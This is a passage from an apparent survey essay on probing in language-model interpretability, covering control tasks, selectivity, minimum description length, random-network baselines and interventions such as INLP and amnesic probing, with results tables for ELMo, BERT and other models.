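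The closest match in method is a third, the concept activation vector, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced for image models in 2018. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, describe it as the vector perpendicular to a linear boundary between activations for a concept and activations for other inputs. For a concept such as "striped", one would collect images with and without stripes, train a linear classifier on their activations, and keep its weights as the direction. This already has the single concept and the two contrasting sets of examples that later work on truth would use, a year before the structural probe. Davies and Khakzar discuss concept vectors and linguistic probes together because both assume that properties lie in linear subspaces. (They call this whole family "structural probing", a much broader use of the term than Hewitt and Manning's.)

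Research on Othello provides a documented link between parse trees and truth directions. In their Othello paper, Li and colleagues cite Hewitt and Manning when they explain what a probe is, and give the depth of a word in a parse tree as one example. Four of the researchers, Kenneth Li, Fernanda Viégas, Hanspeter Pfister and Martin Wattenberg, then co-wrote a 2023 paper on making language models more truthful by editing their activations along selected directions. Zou and colleagues cite both papers. Wattenberg had also worked on concept activation vectors and on the geometry of parse trees in BERT, so the same few people carried ideas between image models, syntax and truth. Syntax probing was therefore one of several sources for the later methods, and probably a smaller one than word analogies or concept vectors.

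## Control experiments: what the model encodes and what the probe learns

A probe learns from labelled examples, so its accuracy may partly reflect what it learned from them rather than what the model encodes. Zhang and Bowman (2018) raised this concern in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, after their probes identified parts of speech from untrained recurrent networks almost as accurately as from trained ones.

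A probe can do well on a random network by memorising words. The network scrambles each word's vector, but different words still end up with different vectors. With enough labelled data, the probe can learn which vectors usually represent "store" and that "store" is a noun. Most English words have one usual part of speech, so a memorised word list often gives the right answer. When Zhang and Bowman gave the probes much less training data, the trained networks did clearly better than the random ones, presumably because the probes no longer had enough examples to build such a list.

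### Control tasks and selectivity

A few months after the structural probe, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a direct test for memorisation. They kept the trained network and changed the labels. For part-of-speech tagging, their control task draws one of 45 tags at random for each word in the vocabulary, and every occurrence of the word gets that tag. If the draw makes "store" an adverb, it is an adverb in every training and test sentence. ELMo cannot have learned these labels from text, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. Selectivity is the difference between two scores:

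selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

For example, a probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, trained on ELMo's first layer, got 97.3% of real tags and 92.8% of random tags right, so its selectivity is 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5. A linear probe on the same activations got 97.2% and 71.2%, for a selectivity of 26.0. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the larger one could have reached nearly the same score by memorising words.

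| Probe | Size | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | full | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers | 1,000 units each | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| Linear | limited to 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer | 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers | 10 units each | 97.2% | 81.7% | 15.4 |

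Some selectivities are off by 0.1 because of rounding. Shrinking the probes lowered their accuracy on real tags by at most 0.2 points and made them much worse at memorising. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the usual probes were far larger than they needed to be. Penalising large weights also helped, as did training on fewer sentences. Dropout, the most popular remedy at the time, randomly switches off parts of the probe during training. It mostly didn't help with the multilayer probes.

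They built a second control task for parse trees, where the real task is to pick each word's head. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary follows one of three arbitrary rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The simplest probe, a bilinear one that scores each pair of words with a single matrix, found 89.0% of real heads and 82.4% of arbitrary ones. A probe with one hidden layer found 92.3% and 93.0%, so its selectivity was −0.7.

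Selectivity can be negative even when ELMo encodes information about heads. The arbitrary rule depends on one word, while the real head depends on the whole sentence, so the real task should be harder for a probe that memorises well. Because selectivity is the difference between scores on two tasks of unequal difficulty, its value is hard to interpret on its own. Hewitt and Liang didn't dismiss the multilayer probes on this task, because they took the higher accuracy as a sign that a bilinear function misses some of what ELMo encodes about trees.

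Selectivity is more useful for comparing networks. Hewitt and Liang ran the linear part-of-speech probe on both of ELMo's contextual layers and on an untrained LSTM that received ELMo's word vectors. The structural probe was evaluated against the same untrained baseline.

| Activations | Real tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6% | 31.4 |

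The probe tagged parts of speech hardly more accurately from layer 2 than from the untrained LSTM. But it was much worse at memorising arbitrary tags from layer 2, with about 65% accuracy compared with 76% from the untrained LSTM. Word identity is harder to read from layer 2, so the probe probably relied more on something ELMo had computed from context. The same reasoning casts doubt on the common view that layer 1 represents parts of speech better than layer 2, since layer 1's slightly higher accuracy may come from easier access to the words themselves.

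Barez and colleagues, who recommend control tasks for current interpretability research, go further and take high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property. This inference needs care, because the untrained LSTM in the table reached a selectivity of 20.6 without having learned anything from context, although its input word vectors were trained. Selectivity also rises whenever a probe gets worse at memorising, regardless of the network being probed.

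### The objection from information theory

Selectivity favours simple probes. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued for the opposite policy, which is always to use the most accurate probe available. They define the aim of probing as measuring the mutual information between an activation *R* and a label *T*:

*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*)

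*H*(*T*) is the entropy of the label, the average number of bits needed to specify it without any clue, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is the average number still needed when the activation is known. In Pimentel and colleagues' English data, a part-of-speech tag takes 3.61 bits. Given an activation from multilingual BERT, their best probe left 0.23 bits. A worse probe would leave more because it would use less of the information in the activation. Each probe therefore gives a lower bound on the true mutual information, and the best probe gives the tightest bound. On this view, weakening a probe on purpose only makes the estimate less accurate. They call the choice between "the model encodes it" and "the probe learned it" a false dichotomy.

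Their next step is more damaging to the whole enterprise. By the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem, no computation on a signal can add information about anything outside it. BERT computes its activations from the sentence alone, so these cannot contain more information about the parse than the sentence does. They also contain no less, provided that two different sentences never produce exactly the same activations, because one could then in principle work backwards from the activations to the sentence. In symbols:

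*I*(*T*; sentence) ≥ *I*(*T*; BERT(sentence)) ≥ *I*(*T*; sentence)

The two ends are the same, so all three quantities are equal. The argument doesn't depend on training. A network with random weights almost certainly keeps sentences distinct too, so it contains exactly as much syntactic information as BERT, and so does the printed sentence. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers would learn about the language from perfect probes, but nothing about the network.

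The theorem is sound, but it refutes a claim that the better probing papers didn't make. Hewitt and Manning claimed only that a linear map can recover a sentence's syntax tree from BERT's activations, not that BERT adds syntax to the sentence. Pimentel and colleagues accept this reading. They write that BERT may make syntactic information easier to extract, and they leave a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction" to future work. Their argument does show that we can't say how much syntax a model contains without specifying the probe used to read its activations.

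Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks. "Love" can be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another, but a control task gives it the same tag in both, so the ideal solver is a lookup table with no trained weights. Choosing probes for selectivity therefore means choosing those that memorise badly, although knowing a language involves memorising a lot of vocabulary. The two sides also interpret the same errors differently. Hewitt and Liang found that their multilayer probe often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name instead of a singular one. They suspected that the probe had combined separate cues for "plural" and "name" into a distinction that ELMo doesn't encode. For Pimentel and colleagues, one mistake of this kind is a reason to want a better probe, since the multilayer probe makes fewer errors overall.

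*Probing via Prompting* (2022), which extracts parts of speech with a prompt instead of a separate classifier, is an awkward case for selectivity. The method scored about 94% on real tags but also 74.48% on random ones, which made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random tags comes entirely from the probe. A model that represents word identity clearly will make any word-by-word labelling easier, including a random one.

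Instead of using control tasks, Pimentel and colleagues keep the real labels and remove the context. They replace each activation with a fixed vector for the word, from a system called fastText, and train a second probe on these vectors. The gain is how many more bits of uncertainty about the label remain with this probe than with the first. For English parts of speech, 0.39 bits remained with fastText and 0.23 with BERT, a gain of 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original 3.61. BERT did better than fastText in only five of eleven languages. In the other six, the gain was zero or negative. A negative gain is impossible with perfect probes, so it must reflect imperfect training on limited data.

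On a harder task, naming the grammatical relation between a word and its head, BERT beat fastText in all eleven languages. The gain was largest in English, at 12% of the total information needed to specify the relation. Pimentel and colleagues took this to mean that BERT encodes little more syntax than a simple baseline, but the percentage understates BERT's advantage. Specifying an English relation takes 4.48 bits, and the words alone provide all but 1.00 of them. BERT reduces that remainder to 0.45, which removes more than half of the uncertainty that context could resolve.

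### Counting the effort in bits

A month earlier, Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, had proposed one way to make ease of extraction precise. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations for a set of sentences, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She can use a probe to compress them. A label to which the probe gives probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits:

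- 0.15 bits if the probe gave the correct label a probability of 0.9
- 1 bit if it gave it 0.5
- 3.3 bits if it gave it 0.1

Bob can decode the message only if he has the same probe, so Alice has to send the probe too. The description length is the number of bits needed to send the labels plus the number needed to send the probe. This total is small if the activations arrange words so that a simple rule separates the tags, but large if the probe needs a separate entry for every word, even when its accuracy is high.

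Voita and Titov account for the probe's complexity in two ways. In the variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights, each only as precisely as necessary, so weights that hardly matter take almost no bits. In the online code, she sends labels but no weights. She sends the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed, and she and Bob train identical probes on them. She uses the trained probe to compress the next portion, up to 0.2% of the data, then they retrain and continue with ever larger portions until Bob has all the labels. A probe that learns from few examples shortens the code because it starts compressing the labels well early on.

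They tested the code on ELMo with Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech tasks. The probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units and was one of the types that had shown almost no selectivity. Without compression, the 950,028 training labels would take about 5,100 kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (words without context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
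| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

At layer 1, accuracies on real and random tags are less than six points apart, but the random tags take five and a half times as many bits to encode. The probe can learn both tasks, but it needs a much more complicated rule for the random tags. At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, so its selectivity is negative, yet the real tags still have the shorter code. These figures are for the variational code, and the online code gives the same pattern (96 kilobits for real tags and 515 for random tags at layer 1). Voita and Titov report that code lengths stayed stable over ten sizes of probe, while accuracies did not.

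Measuring description length largely answers the information-theoretic objection. The printed sentence contains all the syntax there is, but a probe that extracted it would have to be a parser, which takes many bits to describe. Two sources can therefore hold the same information and still give very different description lengths. Description length and selectivity can also disagree. Layer 2 of ELMo was more selective than layer 1, but the real tags take fewer bits to send from layer 1. Description length seems the better guide to how easily a probe can extract the tags, since selectivity also depends on how easily it can extract the words. But description length still depends on the family of probes that Alice and Bob agree to use, so the researcher's choices still affect the result.

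A more recent approach does not require training a probe. Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had a reasoning model, Ministral 3 8B, work out nested true-or-false expressions in writing, one step at a time. For each step, they divided the activations into those where the answer was "true" and those where it was "false". They calculated how many dimensions a random subspace needs, on average, for a flat boundary to separate the two groups within it. The groups were easiest to separate just before the model wrote down the answer to that step. The separation then collapsed and partly returned when a later step needed the answer. An ordinary linear probe stayed accurate between the collapse and the return, so a probe can evidently still read a value long after it is no longer in its most accessible form.

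### Nonsense sentences

None of these controls tests whether a syntax probe relies on syntax. In "the chef ate the soup", a probe could link "chef" to "ate" because chefs eat, without using grammar. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, removed such clues with sentences in the style of Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". They replaced the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the test sentences of an English treebank with invented words, keeping endings such as the plural "-s". The sentence about the chef who was out of food might become "The plirk who ran to the skeb was out of thoal". A reader can still parse it, and the correct tree is unchanged.

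They trained two probes on representations of normal sentences from the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, then tested them on both normal and nonsense sentences. The probes were Hewitt and Manning's structural probe and the perceptron probe, which trains the same kind of matrix to predict the edges of the syntax tree. The share of true edges that the perceptron probe recovered fell by an average of 15.4 points on nonsense, but BERT still led word vectors that carry no context by 20.4 points.

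The structural probe did worse. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell scored it by the correlation between predicted and true distances, and compared its scores with those of a baseline that ignores the words and returns a typical tree for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037 and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 dropped to 0.580, just below the 0.584 obtained by linking each word to its neighbour. The leads were small even on normal sentences, which suggests that one can guess much of a tree from sentence length alone.

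So the probes do rely partly on meaning, or at least on familiar words, but the experiment doesn't separate these explanations. BERT has never seen an invented word and probably receives it in fragments, so the activations may be worse for reasons unrelated to meaning. Gulordava and colleagues' English models scored only seven points lower on agreement when tested on nonsense sentences that used real words in absurd combinations. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell make no claim about what BERT knows, because the probes may be at fault, and they recommend training future probes on nonsense as well.

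They also point out that there are few possible unlabelled trees for a short sentence. Five words can form only 5³ = 125 trees without arrows or labels. Choosing a root and labelling each of the four edges with one of the 36 relations in their annotation scheme raises the number to 5 × 125 × 36⁴, or just over a billion. A probe can exploit the fact that some of the 125 trees are very common, but this would be much harder with a billion.

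### Sentences built to fool the probe

Test scores on ordinary text can hide systematic errors, because most links in ordinary text are short and easy. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, generated 80,000 sentences that vary one difficulty at a time. They tested the structural probe and their own polar probe, which adds labels and arrows, on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7b and BERT-large. The sentences include these types:

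- extra words between subject and verb: "The mouse quickly and silently moves"
- phrases with other nouns: "The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves"
- clauses inside clauses: "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves"
- clauses after clauses: "The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves"

The probes lost the most accuracy when linked words were far apart in the sentence. When a subject and verb were three words apart, accuracy on that link had already fallen by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy also fell with depth in the tree, and in ordinary text the probes did no better than raw activation distances on links ten levels down. In sentences with nested clauses, the innermost subject and verb are the deepest pair but also adjacent. The probes recovered them better than the outer pairs, so distance in the sentence matters more than depth.

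The polar probe often made mistakes when a single noun came between subject and verb. In "The mouse by the cat moves", it tended to link "moves" to both "mouse" and "cat", at the expense of the link between "by" and "cat", and it produced more wrong trees than right ones. It did worse when the two nouns agreed in number, as they do here, and even worse when the verb was ungrammatical. BERT, which uses context from both sides of a word, was somewhat less prone to the mistake. That fits Hewitt's four-sentence illustration from 2019, in which BERT-large kept subject and verb close together despite the nouns between them.

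These are basic errors on sentences that no English speaker would misread, but the probes still learned more than a rule about neighbouring words. On ordinary text, both were far more accurate than a baseline that uses only the distance between words in the string, and more accurate than the raw activations. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest several causes for the errors, including training data in which most linked words are adjacent, a non-linear code that a linear map distorts, and mistakes by the language models. The first is the easiest to test, by training the same probes on more long-distance links.

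Diego-Simón and colleagues found that the predictability of a word made almost no difference to whether the probes linked it correctly, and inferred that probes should handle nonsense better than long or deep dependencies. This seems to conflict with the Jabberwocky experiment, in which Hall Maudslay and Cotterell's probes performed badly on nonsense. But an unexpected real word is still familiar to the model, so both findings could be true if the probes did worse on the Jabberwocky sentences because the words were unfamiliar.

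### The same controls on newer methods

Some researchers have adapted Hewitt and Liang's control to new material. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) assigns random tags to each word, much as the original did. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) changes what the control holds fixed. Its probes take activations from the written reasoning of LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B and predict which will lead to the right answer when patched into another run. Early activations lead to the right answer more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting position.

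The paper therefore uses one control that gives all activations at a position the same random label and another that shuffles the real labels within each position. It measures selectivity in AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure; guessing scores 0.5. Against the shuffled labels, all 50 main probes had positive selectivity, averaging 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen. Controlling for position is a better control here than giving each word a random label, because position was the shortcut actually available to the probes.

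Sparse autoencoders have no labels to randomise, so they need a different control. A sparse autoencoder is a network that, following Elhage and colleagues' picture of features, learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers then look at the texts on which a direction is active and try to identify what it represents. The natural control is the oldest one, an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that Heap and colleagues ran this control in 2025 and found that autoencoders recover apparently interpretable features from transformers with random weights.

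The parallel with Zhang and Bowman's 2018 result is close. A random transformer also keeps different words apart, so a direction that responds to one word or a group of related words may look meaningful although the network has learned nothing. This also suggests the best defence of autoencoders. Such a feature reflects real structure in the input, which the random network preserves, but being able to name the feature doesn't show that the model learned it in training. A trained network could still have many features that random ones lack, just as ELMo's second layer differed from the untrained LSTM once Hewitt and Liang used a measure that could distinguish them. Defenders would need to show such a difference using a measure other than ease of naming.

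Another line of criticism compares autoencoders with probes, the method they were supposed to improve on. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers built on autoencoder features with plain probes, and Méloux and colleagues list the paper among those in which autoencoders often fail to generalise to new settings or tasks. If the features were the model's own units, one would expect them to generalise to new data better than a direction fitted to one dataset. However, a probe can only look for something a researcher has already thought of and labelled, while an autoencoder may find concepts nobody was looking for. Comparisons on labelled tasks don't measure this advantage. It is a fair reason to use autoencoders for exploration, but it doesn't help someone who wants to detect a known property, such as deception, and has labelled examples of it.

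Méloux and colleagues want every interpretability method to undergo a formal statistical test against random networks. Their title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard software tested many spots in the salmon's brain without correcting for chance hits, and found some whose activity predicted the emotions in the photographs. Méloux and colleagues trace comparisons against randomised networks to early probing work, including Conneau and colleagues' tasks and the structural probe's baselines.

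For the test, one applies the same method to the trained network and to *B* copies with new random weights. The *p*-value, which estimates how often random computation would do as well, is

*p* = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (*B* + 1)

Méloux and colleagues used 20 copies. If the trained network beats them all, *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. If one copy matches it, *p* is 2/21, or about 0.095, and the result is not significant.

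They tried it on three kinds of linear probe. For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of BERT-base did far better than guessing, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random copies at any layer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed the test, and by smaller margins than a comparison with guessing would suggest. For the latitude and longitude of places, they randomised the layers of a small model, Pythia-160m, but kept its trained word vectors. These vectors already contained some geography, and the trained network did clearly better only in the final layers.

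BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, despite the sentiment result. With 20 random copies, a single unusually high score was enough to make a layer fail, and the probes had only 1,000 sentences to learn from. BERT's advantage over the random copies also grew in the later layers. The result does show that chance was the wrong baseline, because a probe can still detect words like "awful" after they pass through a random network. The choice of what to randomise matters just as much. Keeping the trained word vectors, as in the geography test, measures what the layers add, while randomising everything measures what training as a whole adds.

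Méloux and colleagues call their own test "a very low bar". Even causal methods can produce explanations for random networks, and a method that passes the test may still fail to single out one explanation. They call this problem non-identifiability, meaning that several explanations fit the available evidence equally well, so more data of the same kind cannot decide between them. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For instance, rotating the structural probe's space changes none of its predictions. The ambiguity matters more when the competing explanations differ in substance, as with the two annotation schemes that Kulmizev and colleagues compared. Probes recovered both kinds of tree from the same BERT activations, and comparing BERT with a random network cannot show which of the two, if either, BERT uses.

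## Behavioural comparisons and probe-based interventions: is decoded syntax used?

Control tasks and untrained networks don't test whether a model uses the property that a probe decodes. A parse tree could be decodable from every layer without the model relying on it for any prediction. Some researchers have looked for signs of use by comparing probe scores with the model's behaviour. Others have edited the activations along directions that a probe found, then checked whether the output changed as the grammar predicts.

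### Decoding a property that couldn't help

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models on data in which a grammatical property was useless for the task, then tested whether a probe could still decode it. The task was natural language inference, which means classifying whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. From about 393,000 premise-hypothesis pairs, they kept the 70,000 in which both main verbs are in the past tense, so that tense could not help in choosing the answer. They trained several sentence encoders on this set and matching encoders on an equally large sample of the full collection, where tense varies. They also built sets with only singular subjects and sets with only singular objects.

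The probes were about as accurate either way. On one encoder, which averages the states of a bidirectional LSTM, the tense probe scored 82.8% after past-tense training and 82.9% after mixed training (chance is 50%). In twelve such comparisons, the gap never exceeded 2.7 points. The probes couldn't have just memorised which label goes with each word, because the words that determined the test labels did not occur in the probes' training sentences.

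Much of the information about tense came from the pretrained GloVe word vectors that the encoders started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, the tense probe's accuracy for the same type of encoder fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. This was still above chance, and accuracy again hardly depended on whether tense had varied in the training data.

They also tried an artificial task with strings of the letters a, b and c, in which the hypothesis follows from the premise if both start with the same letter. In one version, they inserted a c at random into half the strings, which did not affect the answer. A probe could still detect the c well above chance. Smaller networks encoded it less clearly but did the task equally well, so a network may keep useless information partly because it has room for it.

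These results show that decodable information isn't necessarily needed, but they don't suggest that language models ignore syntax. A model that predicts every word of a text has much more use for tense than an encoder trained for one narrow decision. The past-tense set also probably contained some present-tense sentences, since the automatic labels agreed with an existing set of tense labels only 89% of the time.

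### Probe scores and grammatical tests in 32 models

If models use the syntax that probes decode, one might expect models whose decoded trees are more accurate to do better on tests of grammar. Agarwal, Jian, Manning and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* on 32 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. They tested grammar with BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The sentences in each pair differ minimally and only one is acceptable. A model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability.

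They trained three probes for each model. The first was the structural probe. The second, the orthogonal structural probe, rotates the activations and then stretches or shrinks each dimension. The third picks out each word's head. They took the best layer of each model, ran the probe on the acceptable BLiMP sentences, and fitted a straight line across the models:

BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × probe score + error

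| Probe | Slope β₁ | *p*-value | Adjusted *R*² | Slope with control probe added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 | 0.109 |
| Orthogonal | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 | 0.102 |
| Head word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 | −0.048 |

A slope of 0.133 means that a model whose trees are ten points more accurate tends to score 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. The structural probe accounts for about 5% of the variation between models (adjusted *R*² = 0.049), and none of the three slopes is statistically significant.

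Some models may have better activations overall, which would improve both their probe scores and their grammar. To account for this, Agarwal and colleagues trained the control probe in the last column on a task unrelated to sentence structure. It takes two words with the same part of speech and predicts the distance between their GloVe vectors, which don't depend on context. If this probe predicts BLiMP accuracy as well as a syntax probe does, the syntax probe's predictive success is not evidence about syntax.

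Agarwal and colleagues also ran the regression separately for each of BLiMP's 13 grammatical phenomena. For subject-verb agreement, the slope was slightly negative and far from significant. Only anaphor agreement, which covers the choice between words like "himself" and "herself", gave a significant result, with an adjusted *R*² of 0.27 for the structural probe and 0.36 for the orthogonal one. They suspect that this result is spurious, because the control probe predicted success on irregular word forms, which should be unrelated to it. But adding the control probe left the anaphor slope almost unchanged, and the *p*-values already account for the 13 tests, so the result may be real.

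A probe's overall score includes many edges that don't matter for a given test, so the study also examined single critical edges, such as the one between subject and verb. It used four of the hardest BLiMP sets, two on subject-verb agreement and two on questions and similar constructions with a displaced phrase. In three of the four sets, for most models, the probe's result on the critical edge agreed with the model's choice of sentence (both right or both wrong) in only 40–60% of cases.

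A match rate close to chance is hard to interpret without knowing how often the probe and the model are each right. If a probe found the edge in 90% of sentences and the model chose correctly in 50%, the match rate would lie between 40% and 60%, however closely the two were related. A comparison within each model is more informative. Agarwal and colleagues tested whether trees were more accurate for the pairs that a model got right than for those it got wrong. They were significantly more accurate for at least five models in only 8 of the 67 sets.

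Because probe scores showed no clear correlation with performance across models, they are a poor basis for ranking models by grammatical ability. Agarwal and colleagues recommend behavioural tests instead, and their data support this recommendation. But their conclusion that probe accuracy does "not at all" predict performance is too strong. With 32 models, the 95% confidence interval for the structural probe's slope runs from about −0.04 to 0.30, which is consistent with a modest relationship or none.

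The correlation is even weaker evidence about whether any one model uses its parse tree. Suppose all 32 models needed a tree to choose verb forms, and all had one that was good enough. Their remaining mistakes would have other causes, such as rare words, and the regression line would be flat, even though every model would fail without its tree. Differences in architecture could also hide a relationship, since only some of the models share BERT's advantage of seeing the text on both sides of each word. Even a strong correlation wouldn't have proved that the models use their trees, since larger or better-trained models might do better on both measures for unrelated reasons.

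Agarwal and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, partly because they had found no correlation whose cause they could investigate. That reason is weak, because a model could use the decoded syntax even if there were no correlation across models, and only an intervention can test whether it does.

### Correcting a network with its own probe

In an early intervention of this kind, Giulianelli and colleagues used probes to predict from an LSTM's states whether the coming verb would be singular or plural. When the LSTM later predicted the wrong verb form, its states had often encoded the wrong number from the subject onwards, before any misleading noun appeared. The researchers therefore stopped the network just after the subject, corrected its states, and let it continue.

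They made the correction with the probe's gradient, which shows how each number in the state affects the probe's error *E*:

*h*′ = *h* − η ∂*E*/∂*h*

The step size η was 0.5. If the probe is a logistic regression with weights *w* and the usual training loss, the formula becomes

*h*′ = *h* + η(*y* − *p*)*w*

where *y* is 1 for a plural verb and 0 for a singular one, and *p* is the probe's estimated probability of "plural". The state moves along the probe's direction towards the correct label, and it moves further the more wrong the probe was.

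In the sentence "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the uncorrected network scored "suggest" slightly higher than "suggests". After the correction, it scored "suggests" clearly higher, and its scores for the words between the edit and the verb barely changed. The correction also made probes on later words more accurate, including probes on parts of the LSTM that Giulianelli and colleagues had not edited. Since several words separated the edit from the verb, the network itself must have carried the corrected grammatical number forward.

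The edit raised accuracy on the agreement test of Gulordava and colleagues from 78.1% to 85.4% for ordinary sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% for nonsense ones. Giulianelli and colleagues call the effect very large, but the edit fixed a net three of the 41 ordinary sentences and a net 18 of the 369 nonsense ones. Giulianelli and colleagues also didn't compare it with an equally large edit in a random direction. Still, the result is the right kind of evidence, because an edit chosen only to change the probe's output also changed the network's choice of verb. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that recent proposals to validate sparse autoencoders by intervention resemble this study.

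### Erasing a property by projection

Another way to test for use is to remove the property and see what the model can no longer do. The standard tool is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in *Null It Out* (2020) as a way to strip attributes such as gender from word vectors. It starts by training a linear probe for the property. If *w* is the probe's direction, scaled to length one, the projection is

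*P* = *I* − *ww*ᵀ, so that *Ph* = *h* − (*w*·*h*)*w*

Here *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The formula subtracts the part of *h* that lies along *w*, so the probe's weighted sum is zero for every word. It changes the activations less than any other projection that does this.

One projection is often not enough, because other directions may carry some of the same information. INLP trains a new probe on the projected activations, removes its direction as well, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label. For example, suppose each activation vector has two numbers, and a researcher wants to erase information about whether a noun is singular or plural.

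| Noun | Activation | After removing (1, 0) | After removing the difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| plural | (1, 3) | (0, 3) | (−1, 1) |
| plural | (1, −1) | (0, −1) | (1, −1) |
| singular | (−1, −3) | (0, −3) | (1, −1) |
| singular | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |

The first number separates plural from singular nouns perfectly. A probe that keeps the boundary as far as possible from the nearest points, as INLP's usual classifier does, would choose *w* = (1, 0). Projecting out *w* makes the first number zero for every noun. But a new probe can still classify three of the four nouns correctly by labelling a noun plural when its second number is above 2. INLP would therefore remove (0, 1) too, which would leave every noun at (0, 0).

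The last column shows an alternative that removes less information. The plural nouns average (1, 1) and the singular ones (−1, −1), so the difference between the means points along (1, 1). Removing that direction with a single projection makes each plural noun coincide with a singular one, so no probe, linear or nonlinear, can separate the two groups. One dimension of other information survives. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposes this method and compares it with INLP on gender in word vectors. One projection hid gender from linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did, and it changed the relations between other words less. INLP did better on one standard measure of bias.

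### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to test which properties BERT relies on when it predicts words. They erased a property from the last layer's activations, passed the result to BERT's word-prediction step, and measured how often BERT still predicted the correct word. In the first experiment, the correct word was visible in the input, so accuracy before erasure was about 94%.

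Removing any direction from a model's representations may worsen its performance, whatever information lies along that direction. Elazar and colleagues therefore removed the same number of random directions as a control. They counted a property as used only if erasing it did more damage than removing the random directions.

| Property erased | Probe accuracy before | Directions removed, of 768 | Word prediction, random directions removed | Word prediction, property erased |
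|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

The probes found phrase boundaries far more accurately than the roughly 59% expected from guessing, yet erasing this information did not hurt performance. Erasing the 12 parts of speech reduced performance by 32 points, while the random control reduced it by fewer than five. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with the damage from erasure (*p* = 0.871), but six properties are too few to establish that the two are unrelated in general. The phrase-boundary result is the better argument because one clear case is enough to show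 that a decodable property can be unnecessary for the next step.

The changes in BERT's predictions are stronger evidence that it uses parts of speech than the drop in accuracy. With the target word masked, erasing part-of-speech information reduced accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17% and on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". Losing the distinction between parts of speech would explain why content words replaced function words, which random damage wouldn't be expected to cause.

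The evidence on dependency labels, the property closest to a parse tree, is much weaker. Elazar and colleagues conclude that these labels matter for word prediction. But INLP had to remove 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions to erase them, and removing 738 random dimensions harmed prediction nearly as much. When the researchers repeated the test with the target word masked, accuracy was 4.67% after either removal, which by their own rule is no evidence that BERT uses the labels.

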